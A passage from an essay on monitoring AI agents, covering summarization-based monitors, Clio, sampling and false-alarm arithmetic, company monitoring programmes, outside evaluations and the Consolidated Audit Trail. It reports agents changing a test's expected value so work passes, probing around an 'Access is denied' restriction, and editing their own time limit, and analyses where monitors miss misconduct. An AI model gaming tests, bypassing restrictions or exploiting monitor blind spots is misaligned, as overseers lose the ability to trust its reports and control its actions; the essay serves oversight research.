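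Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe how Anthropic approached this problem when it first let Claude operate computers, in October 2024. The method has four steps:

1. A language model summarises each interaction. It reduces as many as several hundred thousand tokens of text and images to a few hundred, covering what the user wanted, what happened in the real world and details such as the language used.
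2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report breaks the activity down by type, assesses potential harms and cites representative interactions.
3. The model also assigns a level of harm, using definitions and examples from Anthropic. These labels determine which reports people review.
4. A reviewer reads the report. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Anthropic may then warn or ban the user.

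Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough for deciding whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. Other researchers have since tested the method independently. Apart from known testers' activity, the most harmful behaviour the system found was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

One objection to summaries is that their designers must know in advance what matters. Sumers and colleagues partly address this by also telling the model to flag clearly harmful activity that their instructions didn't describe. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the instructions hadn't specifically covered. But almost any reader would notice those purchases, and a change from 10.35 to 10.34 in a test file is much easier to leave out of a summary.

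Sumers and colleagues describe their work as early research and say the reports on overall patterns are harder to check than the summaries of single interactions. To check the reports, reviewers went back to the originals if they agreed that a report suggested a violation, but they would have had no reason to do so if a report had mistaken a click farm for software testing.

A gap in a summary matters less when the harm is spread across many interactions than when it happens in only one. If 2% of summaries lack something important, a report on 300 interactions draws on about six such summaries. Losing six clicks out of 300 wouldn't hide a click farm, but if one of the six summaries left out the only password theft, the report would miss it.

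A reader with unlimited capacity could find the click farm in the raw interactions, so none of this contradicts the theory behind reading the full record. Sumers and colleagues summarise because a model could review only one full interaction at a time, while hundreds of summaries fit into the same space. The case for their method depends on this limit, so it weakens as models become able to read more at once.

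### Clio and its blind spots

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes another Anthropic system, which finds patterns across many users. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. Software converts the answers into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar, and a standard algorithm sorts them into clusters. A model then gives each cluster a title and short description, based on a sample of its members. Finally, the system arranges the clusters into broader categories that an analyst can browse.

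To protect privacy, the models have instructions to leave out private details when they summarise conversations and describe clusters. The system discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any description that still contains private information. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed on a local copy of Clio that such protections can fail.

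Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. It put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each, which is hard to match with any method that involves human readers.

Clio has caught abuse that reading conversations one at a time would probably have missed. Many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff noticed the size of the cluster and traced it to a group of accounts acting together, which they banned. The clusters also revealed errors in Anthropic's other monitors, one of which kept flagging the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures as harmful.

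These successes don't show that summaries are enough by themselves. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, links results to individual accounts, and lets a few authorised staff read the conversations behind a suspicious cluster. Staff used Clio to decide where to look, then got their evidence from the conversations and accounts. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio's results need further checking before anyone bases a decision on them, and that it can't prove a behaviour is absent. It is also unsuitable for rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because it finds only patterns that many conversations share.

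Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a closer test of working from summaries alone. In a pilot, groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. The researchers wrote the questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and percentages. They still learned a good deal. The Stanford group found that over half of the conversations involved consequential work, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo, a higher share than earlier research had suggested.

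The pilot also showed how much the results depend on a question's wording. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives an invented example in which a researcher asks for each user's attitude to running. Claude will supply one even for a user who only wanted book recommendations, perhaps concluding that this person prefers to sit still. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation and don't allow the answer "nothing", the results will exaggerate how often and how badly things go wrong. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that bad wording had produced misleading categories.

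Such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the underlying conversations. The researchers had tested their questions on a public set of conversations they could read, but people use AI more casually in that set, and some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's data. An overseer who asked a model to list the faults in every run would face the same problem, and would need to read at least some of the runs to discover it.

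### What a process summary keeps

Summaries differ greatly in how much they keep, and a pass or fail score is close to the minimum. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, tested what a fuller summary adds. They wanted to predict how well a new coding agent would do on a whole benchmark after running it on only a tenth of the tasks. Earlier methods chose those tasks and made their predictions from older agents' passes and failures. Duan and colleagues also used written summaries of the older agents' runs, each with the same four fields. The invoicing run might look like this:

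- Task goal: correct a rounding error in the invoicing program, with all 40 tests passing.
- Context explored: three program files, the test results and the file containing the failing test.
- Edits executed: one change to the program that the agent undid, a second that had no effect, and a change to the test's expected total from 10.35 to 10.34.
- Path overview: two unsuccessful fixes, then the edit to the test, after which all tests passed.

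The score for the same run is "pass". The four fields also distinguish between failures that would get the same score, such as making a small mistake in the right file and never finding the file. Duan and colleagues told the summarising model to describe only visible actions and edits, without guessing at the agent's reasoning or judging whether the work was correct. This makes the summary easier to check against the log, but it leaves out the agent's reasons.

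On four benchmarks, the method beat every earlier method it was compared with. Its predictions were off by an average of 4.1 percentage points, and it ranked about 94% of agent pairs correctly. Corrupting or removing the summaries made the predictions worse, so the improvement came from information about how the agents worked.

However, predicting an average score is easier than judging one run, and the experiment didn't test whether anyone could use the summaries to catch misconduct. The four fields also have no place for duties the agent failed to carry out, such as those Feng and colleagues studied. A fifth field could list them, but the summarising model would have to work out what the job required, which has been difficult for models even with the full log.

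### When watching makes behaviour worse

Extra information can waste the overseer's time, and some economists have found situations in which it also does damage, because the person being observed reacts to the overseer having it.

Crémer (1995) showed in *Arm's Length Relationships* that easily obtained information about a worker's performance can make it harder for an employer to commit to threats. In an invented example, half of all applicants for a job are able. When they try, able workers succeed 80% of the time and less able workers succeed 40% of the time. Both do worse when they don't try.

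1. The employer sees only whether a worker succeeded. After a failure by someone who tried, the chance that the worker is able drops from 50% to 25%.
2. A new applicant has a 50% chance of being able, so the employer gains by replacing anyone who fails. Workers believe the threat of dismissal and try hard.
3. Now suppose the employer can easily find out why a worker failed. If the worker turns out to be able and the failure was bad luck, the employer would rather keep them, whatever it threatened before.
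4. Able workers expect this and have less reason to try. Less able workers have less reason too, because the employer will find them out anyway.

The employer gets better at telling good workers from bad ones, but everyone works less. *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard* (Crémer, 2009) adds that restricting the flow of information can give people stronger incentives to reveal what they privately know.

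Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, describes a different problem, in which experts ignore their own judgement to look clever. Prat mainly distinguishes between observing what an expert does and observing the result. The paper's numerical example is abstract, but it can be applied to a fund manager who has to bet on whether a share will rise or fall. Rises and falls are equally likely, and half of all managers are good. A good manager always senses a coming rise, but when a fall is coming, their hunch is no better than a coin toss. A bad manager's hunch is never better than a coin toss. Managers don't know whether they are good, and care only about how likely the client thinks it is that they are.

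If the client sees only whether the bet made money, a profit raises that probability from 50% to 60% and a loss lowers it. Managers therefore want to be right. They follow their hunches and are right five times in eight.

If the client can see the bet as well, following a hunch can be embarrassing. Assuming that managers still follow their hunches, the client would judge them like this:

| | Chance the manager is good if the share rises | Chance the manager is good if it falls |
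| --- | --- | --- |
| Manager bet on a rise | 67% | 50% |
| Manager bet on a fall | 0% | 50% |

When a client can see a manager's bets, betting on a rise never makes the manager look worse than betting on a fall, and sometimes makes them look much better. A manager who senses a fall will therefore still bet on a rise. Once every manager does this, they are right only half the time, and the client learns nothing about which managers are good. The client would do better to promise never to look at the bets.

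This happens only when one kind of hunch is much stronger evidence of ability than the other. If the difference is small, managers go on following their hunches, and a client who watches the bets gets the same performance and a better idea of which managers are good. Fear of being wrong also keeps managers honest, so watching bets is safer when clients can reliably see the outcomes. But Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that observing outcomes can make experts choose whatever is most likely to be right, which is bad for the employer when some mistakes are far worse than others. An agent that deletes files because they are probably unwanted will usually be right, but a wrong deletion could be disastrous.

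Prat mentions evidence from Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny, who found in 1992 that US pension funds earned less on their shares than mutual funds did. Pension fund clients question managers about their strategies, while most people who buy mutual funds look only at returns. The finding is consistent with Prat's theory, but the two kinds of fund have different clients and may differ in other ways.

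Both theories are about people who worry about their jobs or reputations, so they probably don't apply to AI agents. An agent doesn't lose a salary when a customer stops using it. Crémer's problem is also easy to solve for software, because a program can withdraw an agent's access after a failure without giving anyone the chance to relent.

Training is a closer parallel to Prat's model. If a developer rewards an agent for steps that look competent, the agent may learn to take those steps even when they don't help. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to protect its reputation. The risk comes from rewarding what the record shows, so an overseer who reads logs only to catch bad runs doesn't create it unless the findings are used in training.

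The theories fit the companies that sell agents better, because those companies have customers to lose. If customers study every step, a vendor could make its agent look careful by adding needless checks and long explanations, instead of making it more accurate. A customer who hears a good explanation for every failure might also find it harder to switch to another vendor.

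## The case for storing everything and reading part of it

Overseers can keep a record without reading it, and keeping it usually costs much less. People who hold the third view would therefore store every run and have monitors read them all. Staff would then need to read only what the monitors select and a few runs chosen at random.

This mainly addresses cost. In the earlier example of refused attempts, the full record was worth $14.71 a run, less than the assumed $20 cost of reading it. If a model read it instead, at an assumed $1 per million tokens, a run of 100,000 tokens would cost ten cents to read. The overseer would keep nearly all of that $14.71, provided the model notices refused attempts as reliably as a person would.

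### Sampling and false alarms

Suppose an agent completes 100,000 runs in a month and 20 of them are bad. The overseer's staff have time to read about 1,000. If they choose at random, each bad run has a 99% chance of going unread, and the chance that they miss all 20 is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

So the sample has about an 18% chance of containing a bad run. The staff would have to read about 10,900 runs to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one.

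Random samples are better for estimating how common something is. If 1,000 random runs contain nothing bad, the overseer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%. That rules out a fault that affects one run in fifty, but a rate of 0.3% would still mean 300 bad runs in the 100,000.

Now suppose a monitor reads everything, catches 90% of the bad runs and has a false alarm rate of 1%. (Measured rates vary widely with the task and what the monitor can see.) It flags 18 of the 20 bad runs and about 1,000 of the 99,980 acceptable ones. The staff read the 1,018 flagged runs, about as many as before, and find 18 bad ones when they would otherwise probably have found none. Even so, only one flagged run in 57 is bad, because acceptable runs are far more common.

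A second monitor can check the runs that the first one flagged. If it is equally good and its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's, it keeps about 16 of the 18 bad runs and 10 of the 1,000 false alarms. The staff then read about 26 runs, most of them bad. The overseer could instead have the staff read every run that either monitor flags, which would catch nearly all the bad runs but double the reading compared with using one monitor.

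| What people read | Runs | Bad runs among them | Staff time at 15 minutes a run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 100,000 | 20 | 25,000 hours |
| A random 1% | 1,000 | 0.2 on average | 250 hours |
| Runs that one monitor flags | 1,018 | 18 | 255 hours |
| Runs that both of two independent monitors flag | 26 | 16 | 7 hours |
| Runs that either of two independent monitors flags | 2,009 | 20 | 502 hours |

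The last two rows are too optimistic, because real monitors' mistakes are not independent. When one monitor flags an acceptable run, there is usually a reason, and another monitor is likely to flag the run for the same reason. For example, a manager might tell an engineer in a meeting to clear out an old database, and the engineer passes the job to an agent without explaining why. The log shows only that an agent deleted a database, which will look suspicious to any monitor that reads it, however many the overseer uses. If the second monitor repeats half of the first one's false alarms and also flags 17 of the bad runs, the staff have 517 runs to read instead of 26.

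Two monitors can miss the same runs for similar reasons. If two bad runs got past the first monitor because the log contains nothing odd, the second will probably miss them too, and sending people everything either monitor flags won't help. Two models trained on much the same text may also miss the same problems. A second check helps more when it draws on different evidence. In the invoicing run, a program that recalculated a few invoices using hand-written rules could find the wrong total even if every model that read the log had accepted the agent's explanation for changing the test.

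### How AI companies choose what people read

OpenAI uses a system like this for the coding agents its staff use. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes how it worked in March 2026. After a session ended, a monitor built on the GPT-5.4 Thinking model read the whole conversation, including the reasoning text, tool calls and their results. Within 30 minutes, it assigned the session a category and severity level. Suspicious cases went to human reviewers, and OpenAI's safety oversight and security investigation teams reviewed the more serious ones.

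In five months the monitor read tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by OpenAI's own tests. No real conversation reached the highest severity level. If there were 20 million runs, that is one moderate alert per 20,000 runs, or about seven a day, which a small team can handle. A 1% false alarm rate would have produced 200,000 alerts, so this monitor must have raised moderate alerts far less readily than the one in the example. But a monitor that seldom raises alerts may also miss more, and OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure how much this one missed in ordinary use.

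The monitor found problems that OpenAI could act on. In one case, an agent met an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways to get past the restriction before settling on an approach that complied with it. OpenAI concluded that its instructions to the agent had encouraged this and rewrote them. Such incidents then became less frequent but didn't stop. A pass or fail score for the task would not have shown OpenAI that the instructions were at fault.

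The monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic, mainly from custom or local setups. That could still be as many as 20,000 runs out of 20 million. If agents are more likely to misbehave in these setups, the missed runs would contain a disproportionate share of the misbehavior.

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, examines how much outsiders can learn about offline monitoring, the review of an agent's actions after it has taken them. OpenAI and Anthropic both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, invented records of harmful things a misaligned agent might do. GovAI concludes that people outside the companies can't judge from the published results how well the monitoring works overall.

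Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these invented records, but not how many of them reach a person, and later filters can discard a record that the first monitor flagged. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of attacks, the filters pass on 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 75% of what they see. The whole process then catches

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 54%

of the attacks, although the published figure would be 90%. OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately. GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

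GovAI asks companies to publish the share of output they monitor for each type of use, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human reviewers, the share that reviewers then escalate, and the delay before detection. It also asks that the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, because otherwise outsiders can learn little from the other figures. This is the hardest request to satisfy, because nobody has many real attacks to copy.

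Outsiders have begun to test the systems directly. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff spent three weeks probing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported similar results at OpenAI, where a METR employee worked with one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. These tests show that success against a company's own synthetic attacks can overstate how good its monitoring is, though they don't measure how often real agents escape notice.

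The same month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access much like an employee's, and that METR would publish its assessments of risk. Anthropic wants outside evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does, without having to publish information that could help attackers or competitors. This arrangement is a version of the third view for outsiders, because the company keeps the records and a trusted reader chooses which to open.

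### Finding the right page of a long run

Even a well-chosen run can be too long for anyone to read. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) analyses a run from one of the CRUX initiative's tests of whether agents can do machine-learning research. A Claude Opus 4.7 agent received a research brief based on a finished but unpublished machine-learning paper and had to write its own paper. It launched helper agents 79 times and received 57 messages from a human operator. The run produced about 13 million tokens, 89% of them in the helpers' work. If a token averages three quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 650 hours, or sixteen working weeks, to read it all.

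Transect is a free software package from UK AISI that converts such a run into a timeline. It first divides the run into turns, one for each output of the main agent. Structural scanners then copy facts from the log, such as when the operator wrote or how many tokens the agent used. Judged scanners use a language model to label what the agent was doing, from a list of categories the evaluators define in advance. In this run, the list included debugging, designing experiments and writing up. Each label links to the turns it came from, so a reviewer who doubts it can open the original text.

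Those links are the main difference between Transect and an ordinary summary. Someone who reads "updated the test file" in an ordinary summary of the invoicing run has to trust it or search the log, but a link lets them check it in a few seconds. Pilditch and colleagues worry that AI reading tools could otherwise end up "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims".

The timeline showed a long opening stretch of sorting out permissions and a long final one of writing and reviewing. Only two of the main agent's 580 outputs were labeled as forming hypotheses. This might mean the agent rarely had new ideas, but each output could carry only one main label, so the scanner may have missed ideas that came up during other work. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence that something didn't happen, and an overseer who searches a timeline for misconduct should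 do the same.

They also checked the references in the agent's paper against three public databases. Of 46 references, 18 had no match, compared with 4 of 69 in the paper by human researchers. A reviewer with 13 million tokens to examine should start with those 18, although a missing match doesn't prove that the agent invented the reference.

Repeated checks by the same model aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands a category may make the same mistake every time. In the experiment, Claude Opus 4.7, which had also done the research, labelled every output five times, and all five labels agreed for 81.7% of outputs. Pilditch and colleagues stress that this measures consistency, and that only a comparison with something like experts' own labels could measure the model's accuracy.

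Links can lead only to what the log contains. The researchers found 922 times when one agent session read a file that another had written. They couldn't tell the purpose of 558 of these reads, and suggest that future logs keep file versions and the results of each read. An overseer who plans to store everything still has to decide what the software will record.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

US securities regulators have tried this approach on a large scale. In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. The Dow Jones Industrial Average was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest, and shares in some sound companies briefly traded for a penny. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, needed until September 30 to publish their full findings. They found that one large investor played a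 central part. Its computer program sold 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace based on trading volume and without regard to price.

The inquiry took so long partly because no single record covered the whole market. Exchanges and other self-regulating bodies kept their own data, which the SEC's *Proposed Amendments to the National Market System Plan* describes as inconsistent from one body to the next. In July 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required these bodies to design and run one shared system, the Consolidated Audit Trail. Brokers began sending it data in June 2020, ten years after the crash.

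The 154 trillion events in the CAT for 2024 come to about 600 billion per trading day. Regulators search for a particular customer, share or minute when they have a reason to, and programs scan for suspicious patterns, but nobody reads the events in order. Dividing the 2025 budget of $248 million by the 2024 event count gives about $1.60 per million events, so a single record costs almost nothing. The total budget was still more than four times the SEC's original estimate. *The CAT's Ninth Life*, a commentary by the law firm Katten, lists the rise in costs among the reasons for the SEC's current review.

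Much of the dispute has been about who should pay. The exchanges own the company that runs the CAT, and at first they funded it with loans. CFO Brew's *SEC approves new funding proposal for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2023) describes the plan meant to replace those loans with fees based on the number of shares traded. SIFMA, which represents brokers, investment banks and asset managers, complained that brokers would bear over 80% of the cost. The exchanges kept control of the system. Katten notes that each exchange has a vote on the committee in charge, and that critics think this gives groups owning several exchanges too much influence over budgets and design.

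The American Securities Association, another industry group, and the trading firm Citadel Securities challenged the plan in court, and a federal appeals court threw it out in July 2025. The judges held that the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their entire share of the costs on to brokers and had relied on an outdated economic analysis. The exchanges then filed a revised funding model with the SEC.

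Privacy was the other main complaint. The CAT records the trading of millions of people who aren't suspected of wrongdoing, in case regulators need the records later. Trade groups that responded to the SEC's 2026 review called this an "Orwellian" threat, according to PLANADVISER's *Consolidated Audit Trail Revamp Backed by SIFMA, Investment Trade Groups*. The database also attracts thieves. The SEC proposed stronger security for it in August 2020, in another document called *Proposed Amendments to the National Market System Plan* (2020). In February 2025 it went further and let brokers stop sending customers' names, addresses and years of birth, so a breach can't expose any of those details that brokers leave out.

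The SEC opened its review in April 2026, citing civil liberties and cybersecurity as well as cost, and asked whether to abolish the CAT. SIFMA responded in June with *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, which blames flaws in funding and governance for insular decision-making and large cost overruns, and urges the SEC to pay for the system through its own budget request to Congress.

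The SEC has largely accepted that idea. On November 20 it proposed to rescind Rule 613, as Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports. Under the proposed replacement, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), the SEC would take over the CAT from 29 exchanges and associations, and Congress would fund it. Brokers and exchanges had fought over who should pay for the CAT, but SIFMA, Nasdaq, Cboe and Citadel all supported asking Congress to do so. The public has until January 25, 2027 to comment.

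Exchanges and brokers would still report substantially the same trade data. The SEC found it could do without some personal details, but it is not proposing to go back to trade reports. This suggests that regulators value being able to look up the steps behind a trade. It doesn't prove that the benefits exceed the cost, because a regulator that doesn't pay the full cost of a record may ask for too much data.

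The November proposal would also require firms to keep most of the clocks that time-stamp trading within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, check them during the day, and store the results for at least three years. If two firms' clocks are out of sync, investigators can't tell whether an order caused a price change or followed it. Teams of agents raise the same difficulty. Pilditch and colleagues could put file accesses in the order the logs listed them, but couldn't work out from this how much time had passed between them.

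The CAT also shows that a record of "everything" always leaves something out. It covers shares and options but not futures, so it wouldn't have contained the futures sales that were central to the official account of the Flash Crash. It also would have missed the orders of Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom US prosecutors charged in 2015 with spoofing the same futures market, including on the day of the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty the next year, though how much his orders contributed to the crash is still disputed. Prosecutors could bring the case because the futures exchange had kept its own record of orders, which investigators could go back to years after the official findings.

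Storage is easier for an AI company that runs its own agents because it already has their logs in one place, while the CAT has to combine the records of many competing firms. The quarrels over money and control are more likely to arise when a customer wants a vendor's logs, or when an outside body wants access to several companies' records.

### What keeping and searching agents' records costs

Computing is the easiest cost to calculate. METR's October 2026 proposal on access to AI companies' records suggests capacity for about 400 million input tokens a minute for sweeps, in which AI models search the records on a large scale. That would be enough to read 4,000 runs of 100,000 tokens each minute, and comes to 576 billion tokens a day. Prices differ widely between models, so the bill depends heavily on which one does the reading:

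| Assumed price per million input tokens | Cost per day | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.10 | $57,600 | $21 million |
| $1 | $576,000 | $210 million |
| $5 | $2.9 million | $1.05 billion |

These figures leave out the tokens the models write in reply. They are also based on customers' prices, whereas a company running its own models would pay only for the computing. METR thinks less capacity would probably be enough. At $1 per million tokens, the full capacity would cost more per year than the CAT's 2026 budget of about $156 million, and an outside evaluator could hardly afford it alone. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which would pay for about four months of sweeps if it spent the money on nothing else. In practice, the company being examined would have to supply the computing, which would give it some influence over how much the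 evaluator could search.

Storing logs costs much less than reading them. At four characters a token, even the 13-million-token research run takes up only about 50 megabytes. A million runs of that length would take up about 50 terabytes and cost about $1,000 a month to store, at an assumed two cents per gigabyte. Screenshots, copies of files and backups could multiply this many times, and storage would still cost little compared with reading. The cost of storage is therefore a weak reason to delete text logs, though privacy can be a strong one.

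Reviewers' attention is scarcer than storage. The 255 hours of reading in the example would keep one or two people busy for a month, assuming 15 minutes is enough to judge a run. Reviewers also need to understand the subject the agent is working on. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where researchers test coding agents. Some results looked complete until the researchers examined how the agent had got them and found a shortcut or a mismatch in the data. A reviewer who knew only software might have accepted those runs.

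Passi and Singh agree with the third view's premise that agents lose much of their practical value if people have to review every action. But they warn that companies often make users responsible for catching failures without giving them the time or authority to do it. They also argue that reliable agents can be harder to supervise than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent. Reviewers working through a queue of alerts could grow complacent too. After dismissing fifty false alarms in a row, they may not look closely at the next alert, so they could miss some of the 18 bad runs that reach the queue.

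Another drawback is delay. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong customer's files five minutes into a three-hour session. If the monitor starts only when the session ends and takes up to 30 minutes, the overseer may not learn of the deletion until nearly three and a half hours later. That is soon enough to restore a backup or withdraw the agent's access, but too late if the agent has sent the files to a stranger. For irreversible actions, the overseer needs a check beforehand or permissions that prevent them. OpenAI said that faster review might eventually allow such checks.

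Stored records also create privacy risks. An agent's log may contain a customer's passwords, medical details or unreleased code, and the software can't just leave out a "name" field, as the CAT did, because the private details are mixed in with everything else. Showing people only selected logs reduces the exposure. OpenAI argues that its staff see less of their colleagues' work because only suspicious sessions reach a person, but the monitor still reads all of that work and the company still stores it.

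Outsiders find such records harder to get. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll of OpenAI considered whether evaluators could use public conversations instead. These may reveal behaviour that invented test questions don't, since such questions can be narrow or easy for a model to recognise as a test. But public conversations don't show an overseer what a particular agent did in a company's files.

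Anyone who receives copies of the records also becomes a target for attackers. In 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to publicly available models, and had later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Stored records are also of little use if the agent can edit them. In October METR warned that AI systems could start to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and called on companies to protect their observability tools, the software that shows what an agent is doing, as carefully as their most important security systems.

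### Runs that nobody reads

The main objection to the third view is that nobody reads what the selector overlooks. In the example, the monitor leaves 98,982 runs unflagged, and two of them are bad. If staff checked the monitor by reading 1,000 of those runs at random, they would have about a 2% chance of finding a bad one. The monitor's remaining mistakes become harder to find this way as it improves.

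Random reading works better when the misconduct that the monitor overlooks is common. If it occurs in 1% of runs, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one case, though the people reading the sample still have to recognise it. Transect does something similar with its own labels. When evaluators turn on a second round of checking, another model reviews the doubtful labels and some chosen at random. Without the random selection, the second model would never review labels that the first had assigned confidently but wrongly.

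Synthetic attacks can test for rare misconduct, because the overseer can create as many examples as the test needs. But somebody has to think of the attack first, so these tests can miss what nobody expected, as can summaries that list only what their designers thought would matter. Passi and Singh recount an unexpected case from Sakana AI's "AI Scientist", a system for automating research. When its experiments ran over a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A monitor that looked only for refused attempts might have missed this, because a program that can change its own limit can get past it without being refused.

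Reading only flagged runs can also give overseers a false picture of how their agents misbehave. If the monitor detects refused attempts well, most of the bad runs overseers see will contain them, and overseers may conclude that bad runs generally do. They might then tune the monitor to catch more of the same. Researchers who studied high-frequency traders through executed trades alone had a similar problem, because those trades were a misleading sample of the orders placed.

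If an overseer keeps full logs rather than only summaries, a monitor can search last year's runs for a newly discovered kind of misconduct, including runs that every earlier monitor passed. This works only if the logs still exist when somebody discovers the misconduct. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days could not have searched May's runs when researchers noticed the RubyGems attack.

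## How well trading data reveal informed traders

An overseer who keeps every log still has to recognise a bad run from its log. Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1980s, asking whether records of trades in thousands of shares reveal when somebody is trading on private information. Their theories suggest that an informed trader who adapts to the market can make the records look ordinary, whether the records list every trade or only totals. Researchers have also tested the usual detection methods on traders whose private information later became public, and most did badly.

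### What net order flow reveals

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models a market with three kinds of participant. An insider, who could be anyone with private knowledge, knows what a share is worth. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value. Market makers see only net order flow, the sum of the insider's and noise traders' orders, and competition leaves them with no profit on average.

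In the one-round version, the price before trading is p₀ and the true value is v. The insider orders x shares and the noise traders order u, with negative numbers for sales. Both v and u follow bell curves, with standard deviations σᵥ and σᵤ. The market makers see x + u and set the price at

p = p₀ + λ(x + u)

where λ, now known as Kyle's lambda, is the amount by which one extra share of net buying raises the price. The solution takes three steps:

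1. The insider expects the noise traders' orders to average zero, so an order for x shares should earn (v − p₀ − λx)x. This is largest when x = (v − p₀)/(2λ). The insider therefore trades β = 1/(2λ) shares for every dollar by which the price is wrong.
2. The market makers set the price at their best estimate of v. With bell curves, the estimate rises in a straight line with net order flow, and the slope of the line is λ = βσᵥ²/(β²σᵥ² + σᵤ²).
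3. Only one positive pair of values satisfies both equations: β = σᵤ/σᵥ and λ = σᵥ/(2σᵤ).

Suppose σᵥ is $10 and σᵤ is 1,000 shares. The insider then trades 100 shares per dollar of mispricing, and each share of net buying raises the price by half a cent. If the price starts at $50 and the insider knows the share is worth $60, the insider orders 1,000 shares. What the market makers learn depends on what everyone else happens to be doing:

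| Noise traders' net order | Net order flow | Price | Insider's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sell 1,000 | 0 | $50 | $10,000 |
| None | 1,000 | $55 | $5,000 |
| Buy 1,000 | 2,000 | $60 | $0 |

In the first row, the market makers see nothing, although the insider has just placed a large order. On average, half the variance in the share's value stays hidden from them, so their uncertainty falls from a standard deviation of $10 to about $7.07. This fraction doesn't depend on the numbers in the example, because the insider always trades just enough for the informed orders to vary as much as the noise does. If noise trading doubles, the insider trades twice as much and earns twice the profit, and the price is as informative as before.

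The total leaves out who sent which order. A market maker who saw the insider's order separately could divide 1,000 shares by 100 and learn that the share was underpriced by $10, although an insider who expected this would trade differently. But a total can also reveal a lot if the market maker sees it often enough. Kyle also studies a market with many rounds of trading in a day, in which the insider spreads the orders out to avoid moving the price too fast. As the rounds become continuous, prices come to reflect all of the insider's information by the end of the day, even though the market makers see only net order flow. By then the insider has taken the profit, and the market makers still don't know which trader was the insider.

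### Seeing each trade separately

In Glosten and Milgrom's model, published the same year, the market maker sees every trade. Traders arrive one at a time, and each buys or sells a single unit. The market maker doesn't know whether the next trader is informed, but can quote different prices to buyers and sellers and revise both after each trade.

Suppose a share is worth either $60 or $40, with equal probability. One trader in five knows which, and the rest buy or sell at random. If the share is worth $60, the next trader buys with probability 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. If it is worth $40, that probability is 0.4. A purchase therefore raises the chance that the share is worth $60 from 50% to 60%, so the market maker must charge $52 to break even. By the same reasoning, the market maker pays a seller $48. The $4 gap between the prices exists only because some traders are informed.

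Each purchase multiplies the odds of the higher value by 1.5, and each sale divides them by 1.5. After ten purchases and four sales, the odds are 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1, a probability of 92%. Any sequence with six more purchases than sales gives the same answer, so net order flow is a sufficient statistic in this simple version, like the count of invoice mistakes by an agent whose error rate never changes. The full list of trades would become useful if the share of informed traders changed during the day, because trades made when that share was higher would deserve more weight.

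The informed traders in this example trade once, when their turn comes. Back and Baruch (2004), in *Information in Securities Markets*, instead let a single informed trader choose when to trade. In the equilibrium they find, the trader picks the moments partly at random, so informed trades arrive unpredictably, like uninformed ones. As the uninformed trades become smaller and more frequent, the outcome approaches that of Kyle's model. In a busy market, then, a market maker who sees every trade learns little more than one who sees only the total, because the informed trader makes their trades look like everyone else's. Seeing each trade may be more useful where trades are few and large.

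### Counting buys and sells

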